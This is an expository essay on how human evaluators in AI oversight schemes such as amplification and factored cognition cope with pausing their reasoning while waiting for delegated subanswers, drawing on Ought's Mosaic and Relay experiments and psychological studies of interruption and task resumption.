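# Human evaluators who pause their reasoning while waiting for delegated answers

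## Delegating part of a judgement and coming back to it

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces so that its developers can correct the system, train it on the verdicts or withhold it. Checking gets harder as the systems improve. A one-paragraph answer takes a minute to read, but a long report with its own data analysis can take a specialist days, and the person judging it often isn't a specialist. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the phrase "beyond human scale" for the extreme case, in which a single person cannot take in enough of the material to tell good work from bad. Its examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

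One response is to give the person help, usually from other AI systems, through methods called scalable or amplified oversight. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), most of these methods split a hard task into subtasks that are easier to check. They generally involve a person, though *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves open what that person should do. It is also unclear how well the methods work with real people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results "promising but mixed", and in the experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the methods tested did no better than letting people question a model freely.

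Someone who delegates part of a question has to stop reasoning about the whole, wait, and resume when the answer arrives. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of this interruption within an oversight method. But there is a good deal of research on people who stop and restart other kinds of work, and we can argue from those cases to this one if we take care over where they differ. Here, the evaluator is the person who must reach the judgement, a subquestion is a part of the question that she delegates, and a subanswer is the answer she gets back.

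### Amplification and its ideal form

In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a person with a hard question thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help, and an AI assistant answers it. The person reads the subanswer, thinks of the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds, k, answers the original question. The record of one session is the sequence (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A). Person and assistant together should do a little better than the assistant alone, so the developers train the assistant to imitate their joint answers, give the person the improved assistant, and repeat the process. Subquestions can split further, forming a question tree. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, a person might ask which one costs less. Whoever answers that might ask separately about construction and upkeep, and the question about construction might lead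 to another about similar projects elsewhere.

The person asks the subquestions one at a time, so each can depend on the last subanswer, but the person also has to stop k times. The record has no place for what the person was thinking between A1 and Q2. The stops could be short in the training scheme, where a trained model answers, but they are longer when the assistants are people, or AI agents that work for an hour before they report. The 2018 experiments don't show how these stops affect a person, because the person's part in their five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, was taken by a hand-coded algorithm, which resumes exactly where it stopped.

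Christiano's idealised version is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question just as Hugh would if he, too, had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. The process is circular if Hugh merely passes every question on. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, described how to avoid this. Hugh answers whatever he can alone and splits only what is too complicated, as a mathematician might ask for three lemmas and then assemble the proof. Christiano offers HCH as a definition of a person's "enlightened judgment" and calls it an inaccessible ideal. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out one reason it is inaccessible, which is that each time a human consults the tree of copies below, the scheme has to freeze time for that human until the answer is ready.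 Hugh therefore never waits and returns from every consultation with his half-finished thought intact, which no real evaluator can count on.

*Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a non-profit that has tried such trees of subquestions with people, describes the aim as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The subquestions may well be independent of one another, but the evaluator's own task depends on all of their answers and is interrupted while the evaluator waits for them.

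### One evaluator and one report

Suppose an AI system has written a report concluding that a drug lowers blood pressure. The report relies on one clinical trial and quotes a fall of 9 points relative to placebo. An evaluator must judge whether the report supports this conclusion. She knows some statistics but no cardiology, and she delegates three subquestions. Did the trial randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo? Does the analysis match the registered plan, in which the researchers committed before the trial to what they would measure and how? Does the 9-point figure appear in the source the report cites?

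By the time she sends the second of these, she has read half the report and has a few things in mind that she has not written down. More patients dropped out of the drug group than out of the placebo group. Most of the effect seems to come from one hospital. She will reject the claim if the analysis departs from the plan in how it treats the dropouts, but not if it departs in some smaller way.

The wording of a delegated question can leave out part of what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the evaluator asks whether the analysis matches the plan, but wants to know whether it handles the dropouts as planned. An assistant who sees only the question may compare the main outcome, find that it matches, and reply yes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with the roles reversed, in which an AI model split up questions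 and sent the parts it was unsure of to people. The researchers tested this on 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on one set of factual questions and by 25 on a set about long texts, though these figures are rough because each set had at most thirty or so questions. Accuracy did not rise on three sets about deception. The researchers guess that the model divided up the subject matter of each conversation and left out the question of whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

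The suspension is the moment when the evaluator stops reasoning to wait for the delegated answer. She usually has a short gap between learning that she must stop and stopping, called the interruption lag, in which she can prepare to return. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) tested whether having that gap helps people resume. Seventeen employees of a US naval laboratory planned tank missions on a screen while thinking aloud, and the software interrupted them 30 times to have them classify radar contacts for about half a minute. Eight of them got a warning eight seconds ahead, and nine got none. The warned group could be heard preparing to return on an average of 13.5 of the 30 occasions, and the unwarned group on 3.1. In the first of three sessions, the warned group resumed about four seconds faster. After that, the unwarned group sped up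 and the difference was no longer reliable. Trafton and colleagues think one or two seconds of warning might work as well as eight.

What those participants prepared matters more for the evaluator than how fast they came back. Of their preparatory remarks, 79 per cent concerned things visible on the screen and 21 per cent concerned things they had worked out, such as the munitions a tank would need on arrival. Seventeen people talking aloud are weak evidence for a general rule, but if evaluators behave the same way, they mostly rehearse the wrong things. The report will still be there after the wait, but the evaluator may forget her own conclusions that the dropouts matter and that one hospital looks odd.

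While the evaluator waits for the subanswer, she may do nothing else or turn to other work. According to the memory-for-goals model, a leading account of interruptions, an intention fades when a person stops attending to it. If she does nothing else, she can keep her doubts in mind by going over them, which she mostly can't do while working on something else. If the other work is another drug report, she might also carry a detail from one report into the other.

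The resumption lag is the time between her turning back to the report and her first action on it. Experimenters can measure this easily when the first action is a click, but hers may be scrolling to the page she left, which is weak evidence that she has recovered her judgement. She can recover it by remembering or by reconstruction, which means working out where she was from notes and materials. Reconstruction depends on the written state, which is everything about the unfinished reasoning that someone has recorded outside her head. This includes her three subquestions, but it includes her rule about the dropouts only if she wrote it down. She may also make a sequence error, which means doing the wrong step. Repeating a check she had finished wastes time, while skipping the one she was about to do can leave part of her verdict unsupported without anyone noticing.

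When the subanswer arrives, the evaluator has to fit it into her half-finished judgement. Suppose she learns that the analysis departs from the plan in how it treats dropouts. Before the wait she would have rejected the claim for that reason, but an hour later, having forgotten the rule, she may call the departure minor. Combining several subanswers is also hard. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine subanswers whose errors are correlated. If the assistant who checked the plan and the assistant who checked the figure both used the same outdated copy of the trial paper, their two reassuring replies provide little more evidence than one would.

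There is also some evidence that people rely on subanswers when they shouldn't. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) adapted the method of Xu and colleagues, with raters mostly reviewing subanswers that a model had already filled in. The accuracy of the most common answer among three raters rose slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but on questions the model got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The comparison is observational and doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, so the fall can't be attributed to forgetting. Still, an evaluator who only vaguely remembers her doubts when she returns is presumably even less able to challenge a confident reply.

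She could stop less often by batching, which means sending all three subquestions together and waiting once for the answers. But then no subquestion can depend on an earlier subanswer. If the trial turns out not to have assigned patients at random, an hour's work on the registered plan has probably been wasted.

### How a delegated wait differs from an interruption

Research on interruptions mostly concerns events like phone calls, which come at a time someone else chooses, are unrelated to the work, and leave it unchanged. A delegated wait differs in all three respects, and its length is often unknown.

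The evaluator chooses when to pause, which ought to help. *Interrupt me* (Katidioti, Borst and colleagues, 2016) reviews several experiments in which interruptions did less harm between subtasks than in the middle of one, when people had something to hold in memory. In the paper's own two experiments, with 28 and 21 participants, people answered customers' emails about prices and could break off at will to reply to chat messages. About 95 per cent of the breaks came at points where they had nothing to remember. However, participants finished each email about a second faster when the software imposed interruptions at matching points, while the resumption lag stayed the same, at roughly a second and a half. Katidioti and colleagues attribute the difference to the time it takes to decide to stop, and their measurements of pupil size fit that explanation.

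A second hardly matters when the wait lasts minutes. The bigger problem is that the evaluator lacks the freedom those participants had. She delegates when she needs something she doesn't have, which is likely to happen in the middle of an argument, while she is holding several things in mind. But she does control the minute before she sends the question, and can use it to finish the passage she is reading or write down her doubt.

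The wait also serves the task, unlike a phone call. Earlier work that Katidioti and colleagues cite found interruptions less disruptive when they were relevant to the main task, which is a reason to expect less disruption here. That probably holds only while she stays with the drug report. If she turns to another case, her attention is on unrelated work, even if the assistant is still working on her question. But if she keeps reading the report, she may settle on a view before the subanswer arrives and then take the subanswer as confirmation.

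Not knowing how long an interruption will last seems a clear disadvantage. The participants in the tank experiment could learn that each interruption lasted about half a minute. The evaluator cannot tell whether checking the registered plan will take two minutes or two hours, so she doesn't know how much to write down or whether to start something else. If she does start something else, the subanswer interrupts that too, leaving her with two unfinished tasks. McFarlane (1998) anticipated this problem with the software agents of the time, noting that a person who delegates work to a background program still has to supervise it, and that the program can interrupt whatever the person has moved on to.

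The evaluator returns to new information, which could make it harder or easier to resume her reasoning. In the tank experiment, the screen came back with the same mission on it. The evaluator comes back to the same report plus a subanswer, so she has to recall where she was while taking in something new. The subanswer may help her recall. A reply about dropouts reminds her of the dropouts, and according to Trafton and colleagues, people need cues like this to retrieve a suspended intention at all. But the reply reminds her only of what she asked about. She never sent a subquestion about her doubt over the hospital that supplied most of the effect, so no reply will mention it. If she wrote nothing down before she stopped, she may approve the report without going back to that doubt.

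## Ought's question trees and ten-minute relays

The closest thing to a direct test of these pauses is a set of experiments that the non-profit Ought ran in 2018 and 2019 and finished writing up in 2020. Ought wanted to know whether a group can answer a hard question when each member sees only a small piece of it for a short time. Language models could not yet do open-ended reasoning, so people did the work that Ought expected to hand over to models later. Ought did not report how long people took to resume a suspended thought. The experiments are still relevant because Ought took a radical approach to waiting, designing the work so that the person who waits does not need to remember anything.

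### A person who keeps nothing in mind

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought explained the design in a spring 2018 talk. Each question gets a workspace, which is a page that one person works on. That person can write notes on a scratchpad, ask a subquestion or reply to the question. A different person answers each subquestion in a separate workspace and sees nothing of the original page except what the subquestion contains. A question can include a longer text as a pointer, which is a link that people open to see the text, so a question about a novel doesn't have to contain the novel. Stuhlmüller suggested a limit of about 15 minutes per workspace and a few minutes at most for any single action.

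The talk treats the person as a "stateless map" from what is on the page to the next action. The same page should lead to the same action, whoever reads it and whatever they were doing an hour earlier. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype from 2018, relies on this assumption. It stores people's actions, and when the same page comes up again, it repeats the earlier action without asking anyone. Reusing actions this way would be a mistake if they also depended on what people remembered.

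Subanswers still take time to arrive, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* compares three ways to handle the wait. The first is to stop the person's clock until the subanswer comes back, but this gives them extra time to think, which the scheme is meant to limit. The second is to have the person write a simple program beforehand for combining the subanswers, but then they can't react to the subanswers themselves. The third, which Ought prefers, is to stop the clock and give the page to somebody new after each subanswer. Ought admits that this "destroys any internal state" the first person had built up, but thinks the loss is probably acceptable if people can leave notes.

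If this works, an evaluator loses nothing in a two-hour wait, because everything that matters is on the page. She can work on another report in the meantime, and if she goes home, a colleague can finish the judgement. Unlike Hugh in Christiano's idealised scheme, she doesn't need time to freeze while she waits, because she has no half-finished thought to preserve.

But Ought valued the design mainly because it lets other people inspect the reasoning. A system trained only on whether its answers are good might reach them in any number of ways. Stuhlmüller argues that if people approve every step instead, a bad outcome would have to result from steps they endorsed. In the talk, he calls this "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point. Inspection would help with the drug report too. If the evaluator writes down her rule about the dropouts, her supervisor can ask whether it is sensible,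 and three colleagues can apply it separately to see whether they agree.

The difficulty is getting everything that matters onto the page. Ought uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. The first person asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, and the page then shows 1,505,700 and 250,950. A newcomer can see that one more 5,019 must be added and ask for the sum, which is 1,761,669. Nobody wrote the plan down, but anyone who can multiply can work it out from the page. But in the drug report, no newcomer could work out the evaluator's doubt about the hospital, or her rule about the dropouts, from her three subquestions.

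Stuhlmüller expected trouble with some kinds of question. One is an exercise halfway through a maths textbook, which readers reach after building up concepts by solving the earlier exercises. Another is a puzzle that someone can't solve one day but may solve in the shower the next, after a night's sleep. A third is whether a politician's statement is true. People checking this seem to make "incremental updates to opaque internal models", using rules of thumb they find hard to put into words. This kind of fact-checking is very close to an evaluator's work.

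The pointers in Patchwork also let a person batch some subquestions that depend on one another. A person can put the unopened answer to one question into the next, and has to wait only when opening an answer that isn't ready. For example, the evaluator could ask which registered plan covers the trial, ask whether the analysis handles dropouts as that plan requires, and wait once, for the second answer. She still has to stop if she needs to read the first answer to decide what to ask next.

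### Ninety seconds per page

By July 2018, Ought had tried the design only informally, with one user at a time. It planned to have about five people share the work and to find out how much harder this was than one person doing the whole breakdown. That comparison would have been useful here, since someone who works through an entire tree remembers some of it from page to page. Ought's December update doesn't include the comparison, but it does mention that handing out the work by hand proved harder than expected, so a developer wrote a scheduler to do it.

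The December update covers seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, Ought's web app for question trees. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test. Each participant saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds to work on it. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same page at once, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure people resolved subquestions before the questions above them.

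So questions higher up the tree had to wait, and somebody had to reopen each page once the subanswers were in. It matters a great deal whether this was the same person who had left the page. Ought's description of the scheduler doesn't settle this, because none of the three rules returns a page to its previous user or keeps it from them. Ought's earlier writing favours a newcomer. If the scheduler ignored who had worked on a page before, a page in an eight-person session would have gone back to the same person about one time in eight. Most reopenings therefore probably involved one person taking over another's notes, so we can learn more from Mosaic about handing over a line of thought than about resuming one's own.

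Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. These ranges imply a slowdown of six to twenty-four times, or twelve times if the low ends of the two ranges correspond. The figures are rough. Sessions ended after an hour and participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted, so Ought was presumably extrapolating. Ought also doesn't specify whether it means elapsed time or everyone's time added together. If it means elapsed time, and several people were working in parallel, the increase in total labour was even larger.

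Waiting explains only part of this, and perhaps a small part. Someone had to phrase every subquestion so that a stranger could answer it, and the stranger had to read it without knowing the background. Participants were also still learning how to split questions up. They hadn't agreed, for instance, on whether to use all the time allotted to their part of the tree or give some of it back. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. To save time, it introduced "oracles", people with the full background who answered the less interesting subquestions directly.

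Ought also changed its mind about how to keep each person's contribution small. A limit of 90 seconds forces people to delegate, but the "frantic action" it causes may make the problem harder than it needs to be. Ought came to favour a limit on bandwidth, meaning how much people can read and write, for example 400 characters per page. Either limit prevents one person from solving the whole question. Under a time limit, though, writing notes for whoever opens the page next leaves less time for thinking, so people are likely to skimp on the notes, which the design depends on. A character limit gives them as long as they like to decide what to write, but 400 characters is about 70 words, so they might leave out a vague doubt about one hospital.

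### Ten minutes per person

In Relay, Ought's other experiment of 2018, programmers worked on a puzzle in sequence rather than in a tree. Each worked for ten minutes and left, and the next took over the notes and code. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. By December, Ought counted 98 users, who had made 281 attempts at 40 problems in about 47 hours of work and solved four of them.

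*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gives slightly higher totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours, and the same four solutions. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Without a rigorous comparison, they conclude only that the relay is probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players. The low number of solutions is weaker evidence than it looks, because problems got an average of seven attempts, or 70 minutes, which would not have been enough for the hardest ones even if one person had worked without a break. The attempts were also unevenly spread, and only 25 of the 40 problems got five or more.

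The individual chains are more informative than the totals. On one problem, players reached the right answer in three attempts, each building quickly on the last. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code. The error was still there when the last player took over, because ten minutes was too short to understand a large program and find the mistake. An evaluator who trusts her own notes could carry an early error through every later pause in the same way, though she might remember how she arrived at it.

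In a comment on the Relay post, one player wrote that some of the problems they took over came with a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases the player needed all ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The player found that progress was best when there was a next step that someone could carry out without understanding the whole problem. For one puzzle about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime.

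According to Ought, it seemed to help when players spent part of their turn planning for the next person, restating the problem in simpler terms and tidying the notes. It also helped to write tests that would show whether part of a solution was correct, and to keep a list of tasks with the good next steps marked. Without being told to, players began labeling their notes with square brackets and strikethrough so that a newcomer could see what to skip. These habits all improve the written record, and an evaluator could adopt them for her own notes. But Ought didn't test them separately, and wrote at the time that it had learned nothing substantial about which strategies were most promising.

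Good notes can also do harm. The discussion under the Relay post mentions an experiment in which people passed on what they had learned about using a tool. Receiving a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers speculated that the theory led people to stop experimenting too soon. If the same applies to evaluators, one who writes "the randomisation looks fine" before a wait may be less likely to recheck it afterwards, even if the subanswer gives her a reason to.

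### Judging answers instead of producing them

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a change that brought the experiments closer to oversight. From March 2019, participants judged answers instead of working them out. Ought's reasons were that judging is often easier, and that working out an answer to any interesting question required an extremely large question tree.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide, for example, what the author of a music review thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions before deciding. The experts gave competing answers to those as well, and a different judge used the same process to determine which answer was honest. The experts could not lie about the review's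 exact wording, so the judges could rely on quotations.

A judge who asked a question therefore had to wait while another tree grew beneath it. In what Ought calls an extreme example, a tree ran for more than two months without a verdict on the original question. By then 22 people had worked on 195 assignments for 42 subquestions. If one judge was responsible for the original question, that judge had to remember the case or keep notes on it throughout. Ought responded by making the trees smaller. In a new version, the two experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree, and each yielded to the other's answers on the rest.

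The last experiment involved no waiting. Ought (2020) generated 51 arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert, each laid out in advance as a tree of claims. At least four people judged each step, estimating how likely its claim was given the evidence. To combine their estimates cautiously, Ought could take a low percentile. The 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for instance, is 17.5 per cent. An argument counted as valid only if the combined estimate for every step was above a set threshold. The method caught some bad arguments by their implausible steps, but participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, which made the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. These participants never had to resume a paused line of reasoning, so waiting may not explain the problems in the earlier experiments. Ought stopped this line of work at the end of 2019 and built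 Elicit, a tool that at first served forecasters.

### How much of the slowdown comes from resuming

Goldhaber, who led the Relay project, wrote under the Relay post that coming back to a project after a week is a relay between "past Ben, present Ben, and future Ben". The player with the ten-page document also compared returning to one's own work with taking over a stranger's. Another reader asked how dividing work between people differs from dividing it between versions of oneself at different times. Relay can't be used to study this difference, because each turn was supposed to go to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

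A stranger has to learn both the problem and how far the last person got, while the evaluator already knows what the report is about and can read her own shorthand. Relay players were also unsure whether they could trust the code they inherited, and Ought confirms that some of them introduced bugs. Relay therefore probably overstates how hard it is to resume one's own work. It may understate the difficulty in one respect, because a stranger knows that the notes are all there is, while an evaluator may skip hers because she wrongly thinks she remembers.

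Some players also could not have solved the puzzles even alone and without a time limit, so some of the failures had nothing to do with players handing over their work.

If a player needs r minutes of a ten-minute turn to catch up, 10 − r minutes remain for new work, so a problem that needs W minutes of new work takes 10W/(10 − r) minutes in total. Catching up for five minutes doubles the total, catching up for eight multiplies it by five, and at ten minutes the group never finishes, however many people join. Longer notes increase r, so a chain can stall because its notes take too long to read. An evaluator with no time limit has to catch up only once after each pause. If she pauses three times during an hour's judgement and needs five minutes to catch up each time, she works for 75 minutes.

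Splitting up a question is also difficult. Ought had hoped that good ways of doing this would emerge as people played the judging game, but concluded that they don't. It decided that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategies, "not intermittent time here and there". An evaluator who delegates three checks and makes the rest of the judgement herself has less splitting to do, so this part of her overhead should be smaller. To separate it from the overhead of resuming, someone would have to give people the same notes and compare those who return to their own work with those who take over a stranger's.

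### The price of writing a thought down

Even with skilled people and good subquestions, writing down a state of mind and reading it back both take time, and some of it may be lost. If these losses are small, a hundred people who think for ten minutes each, one after another, might get about as far as one person who thinks for a thousand minutes. If the losses are large, some thoughts may be impossible for people working this way, because they require more material than anyone can take in within ten minutes. The ten-page document looks like a case of this. Ought also recognised that the gap between the relay and a single thinker widens when people can delete things from the page, because someone who has worked on it throughout remembers what was deleted and why, while a newcomer sees only the latest version.

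One reply is that a twelvefold slowdown matters little if it is temporary. Stuhlmüller was willing to accept breakdowns of a question that would take people far too much work to carry out, because the plan was to train a model to imitate the results efficiently. That doesn't help an evaluator who has to judge a report this week. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* says instead that people with so little time "can't build up much internal state anyway". This is plausible for someone with 90 seconds but false for an evaluator who has read half a clinical report. Cutting her work into pieces so short that she has nothing to forget would also make her less likely to notice the odd hospital.

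A more persuasive argument is that writing reasoning down takes a lot of effort but is worthwhile because other people can then check it, and a verdict on an AI system that nobody can check may be of little use. This is a good argument as long as the page contains what decided the verdict. The evaluator might write down three respectable reasons but reject the report because of a hunch about the hospital, and an inspector who read her page would find nothing missing. If she always returns to her own cases, this could go unnoticed for a long time. It is more likely to be discovered if somebody else occasionally takes over her page after a wait, since a newcomer who has the three reasons but not the hunch may well approve the report.

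## The video-recorder experiments on how long it takes to resume

Ought designed its workspaces so that nobody would have to remember anything, but an evaluator who returns to her own report does remember some of it. Psychologists have timed how quickly people in roughly her position resume a task, though most of the interruptions they studied lasted less than a minute and the tasks were much simpler than hers. In the most relevant measurements, students programmed a video recorder. The delay before they resumed grew so slowly with the length of the interruption that extending the curve to a whole day gives a delay of about three seconds. That can't be right for someone halfway through a clinical report, but some of the research behind the curve does apply to her.

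### How an intention fades

Early theories of problem solving assumed that people keep unfinished goals in a stack, as a computer program does. The newest goal sits on top, and when the person achieves it, the one below becomes available again, intact. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that there is no good evidence for such a store and that theorists adopted it because it let them postpone questions about memory. In their own model, a goal is an intention to do something, and people remember it the same way they remember facts. When someone asks herself what she is doing, she recalls whichever goal is most active at that moment.

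How active a goal is depends on how often she has thought of it and how long ago she formed it:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times she has retrieved the goal from memory, T is the number of seconds since she formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Rehearsing the goal increases n, which strengthens the goal. If she stops rehearsing, only T increases, and the goal decays. Because of the square root, n must double to keep the activation the same when T quadruples.

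Suppose the evaluator decides to check whether one hospital supplies most of the drug's effect, and concentrates on this goal for 1.5 seconds. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can retrieve a goal every tenth of a second, so n is 15 and the activation is ln(15/√1.5), or about 2.5. She then turns to other work and doesn't think of the hospital again. Thirty seconds later, T is 31.5 and the activation has fallen to about 1.0. It reaches zero when √T equals 15, after 225 seconds. Below zero, in the model, she can't retrieve the goal without a reminder.

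Even that estimate is too generous, because the equation treats her retrievals as evenly spaced over the goal's lifetime, when they all came at the beginning. Trafton and colleagues consider the equation reasonable only for periods up to a few tens of seconds, and give a fuller version that weights each retrieval by how long ago it happened. On the same scale, the fuller version brings the hospital down to the threshold after about a minute.

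She may lose track of it much sooner, because old goals linger in memory and compete with the one she wants. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks from peg to peg. They estimate that people solving it form a new goal about every seven seconds. If each goal is rehearsed for a second and a half, their formula puts the interference level at about 1.9. A new goal's activation starts at 2.5 but falls below that level within six seconds. Rehearsing every goal for longer doesn't help, because it strengthens the competitors too. With three seconds of rehearsal each, a new goal starts only about 0.3 above the interference level, down from about 0.65.

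By the time a person needs a suspended goal, then, other goals are usually more active. In the model, people can still resume their work because of priming. A cue, either in view or in mind, raises the activation of the goals a person associates with it. It works only if she attended to the cue and the goal together before she stopped, and it works better if she associates the cue with few other goals. A table of results by hospital would be a good cue for the evaluator's doubt if she was looking at it when the doubt occurred to her. The title of the report would be a poor cue because she associates it equally with everything she has thought about the report.

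The numbers above shouldn't be read as forecasts for an evaluator. Nobody can observe activation directly, the tenth of a second per retrieval is an assumption, and Altmann and Trafton tested the model by simulating how long people took over each move in the Tower of Hanoi. The model's more useful prediction is that forgetting is fast at first and then slows down, so a few seconds make a big difference early in a wait and almost none later.

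### Waits of three to fifty-eight seconds

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested this prediction. Students programmed a simulated video recorder to record a television show by entering a start time, an end time, a day and a channel. Each setting took several small steps. To enter the starting hour, for example, a student selected a column, clicked the start-hour button, clicked an arrow until the right number appeared, saved it and deselected the column. After three to seven seconds of this, the recorder vanished and the student had to follow a jittery aeroplane symbol with the mouse. Then the recorder came back, and the two tasks alternated until the student finished programming the show. The resumption lag was the time from the recorder's reappearance to the student's first click on it.

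Twelve students took part in the first experiment, with interruptions of 3, 8 and 13 seconds. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average. On trials without interruptions they clicked every 0.95 seconds, so each interruption delayed the next click by about 0.6 seconds. The delay grew by roughly 31 milliseconds for every extra second of interruption. Between interruptions, however, students clicked about twice as fast as on the uninterrupted trials, so they may have made up some of the lost time.

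The second experiment had another twelve students, one of whom Monk and colleagues excluded for ignoring the aeroplane. It used six waits, of 3, 8, 13, 23, 38 and 58 seconds, and produced this curve:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 ln(wait in seconds)

The formula gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after the shortest wait and 1.80 after the longest, and each doubling of the wait adds about 0.13 seconds. It accounts for almost 99 per cent of the variation among the six averages (R² = 0.989). A close fit is easier to get here because the formula has two adjustable numbers and only six points to match, and each point averages over eleven people who may have differed a good deal. Monk and colleagues also found no reliable difference between waits of 38 and 58 seconds, and concluded that the lag begins to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds, although a logarithm never levels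 off completely. With so few students, the data can't settle whether waits of more than half a minute go on adding a little to the lag or add nothing.

The errors deserve more attention than the delays, because from the shortest wait to the longest they became five times as common while the lag rose by less than half. Each student tended to go through the steps in a fixed order, and Monk and colleagues counted a first click that departed from that order as an error. The error rate was 2 per cent after 3 seconds, 6 per cent after 8, 5 per cent after 13, 9 per cent after 23, and 10 per cent after both 38 and 58. Monk and colleagues removed the errors before calculating the lags, so the curve covers only the times a student came back to the right place. Errors did not reliably increase in the first experiment, though, and the UNRAVEL experiments give much better evidence on mistakes of this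 kind.

### What the person does during the wait

In the third experiment, Monk and colleagues kept the waits at 3, 8 and 13 seconds and varied what students did during them. Of 36 students, a third looked at a blank screen, a third followed the aeroplane, and a third heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. The average lag was 1.32 seconds after the blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane and 1.79 after the letters. The students who judged letters made errors on 6 per cent of their returns, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in the other groups. Each extra second of waiting added 39 milliseconds to their lag, compared with 11 milliseconds for the students who looked at a blank screen.

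A wait in front of a blank screen is empty, because the person has nothing else to do, while a wait spent comparing letters is filled. Monk and colleagues think the difference comes from rehearsal, since students could keep the next step in mind while they looked at a blank screen but hardly at all while they compared letters. Rehearsal didn't protect them completely, because a longer wait made them slower to resume even after a blank screen.

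The same difference is far larger in a task that requires a plan. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, used a puzzle in which the player moves five coloured disks among three pegs, one at a time, to match a picture. In the version most relevant here, 27 students planned five moves, then carried them out from memory after the picture disappeared. Interruptions came after the second move and always lasted nine seconds. Without an interruption, the next move took 2.0 seconds. It took 2.8 seconds after an empty wait, 5.2 after a series of easy sums, and 6.8 after one hard sum. A nine-second interruption therefore delayed the next move by 0.8 to 4.8 seconds, depending only on what the student did during it.

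Hodgetts and Jones doubt that rehearsal explains this, because their students were free to rehearse during the empty wait and it still slowed them by nearly a second. They suggest instead that a hard task uses up attention that would otherwise help keep the suspended plan active. On either account, the evaluator should avoid difficult work during a short wait, though doing nothing isn't realistic when the wait is an hour.

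In another experiment, Hodgetts and Jones gave 24 students the sums either in the middle of a puzzle or between two puzzles. Hard sums delayed the next move more than easy ones when they came mid-puzzle, but between puzzles neither kind reliably affected how long students took to plan the next one. The delay therefore comes from holding an unfinished plan, and changing tasks does not seem to cause one by itself. If the evaluator can finish one part of the report before she sends her question, she can probably take on demanding work while she waits without losing much.

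Hodgetts and Jones also tested whether knowing the length of a wait helps. They interrupted 20 students with a form about their mood that took either 6 or 18 seconds. The next move took 4.9 seconds after the shorter form and 6.1 after the longer one. Half the time, students learned the length beforehand and could prepare for as long as they liked. They didn't prepare longer for the longer form, and knowing the length had no effect on how fast they resumed. This only slightly weakens the idea that evaluators suffer from not knowing when a subanswer will arrive, because hardly anyone would prepare differently for 6 seconds than for 18.

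### Cues before and after the wait

If priming matters, people should resume faster when they have a moment to take in the scene before they leave, and slower when the scene has changed by the time they return. Hodgetts and Jones tested both predictions with the Tower of London puzzle in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, also published in 2006. In one experiment, the mood form covered the screen either immediately or after the puzzle had frozen for two seconds. Students took 6.7 seconds to make their next move without the pause and 4.8 seconds with it. Nobody had told them to use the pause, but they seem to have done so anyway.

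In other experiments, the disks had swapped colours when the students came back. Hodgetts and Jones changed the target picture to match, so the correct moves stayed the same. Students took 5.7 seconds to resume, compared with 4.8 when nothing had changed. Turning the pegs from black to grey had no effect, probably because nobody uses the colour of a peg to decide on a move. In a final experiment with 40 students, a three-second pause before the interruption helped only if the colours stayed the same. This is what the model predicts, since a link between a goal and a cue is useless if the cue has gone. Hodgetts and Jones admit that students who saw new colours may instead have stopped to check whether their plan still worked.

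An evaluator's software could easily do the equivalent of changing the disks. If it inserts the subanswer in the middle of the report, the table she was looking at may move off the screen. If it opens a fresh summary instead of the page she left, she loses the table. Changing the colour of the toolbar would presumably do no harm. Nobody seems to have tested this with reports, but it takes little effort to return her to the same page and show the subanswer beside it.

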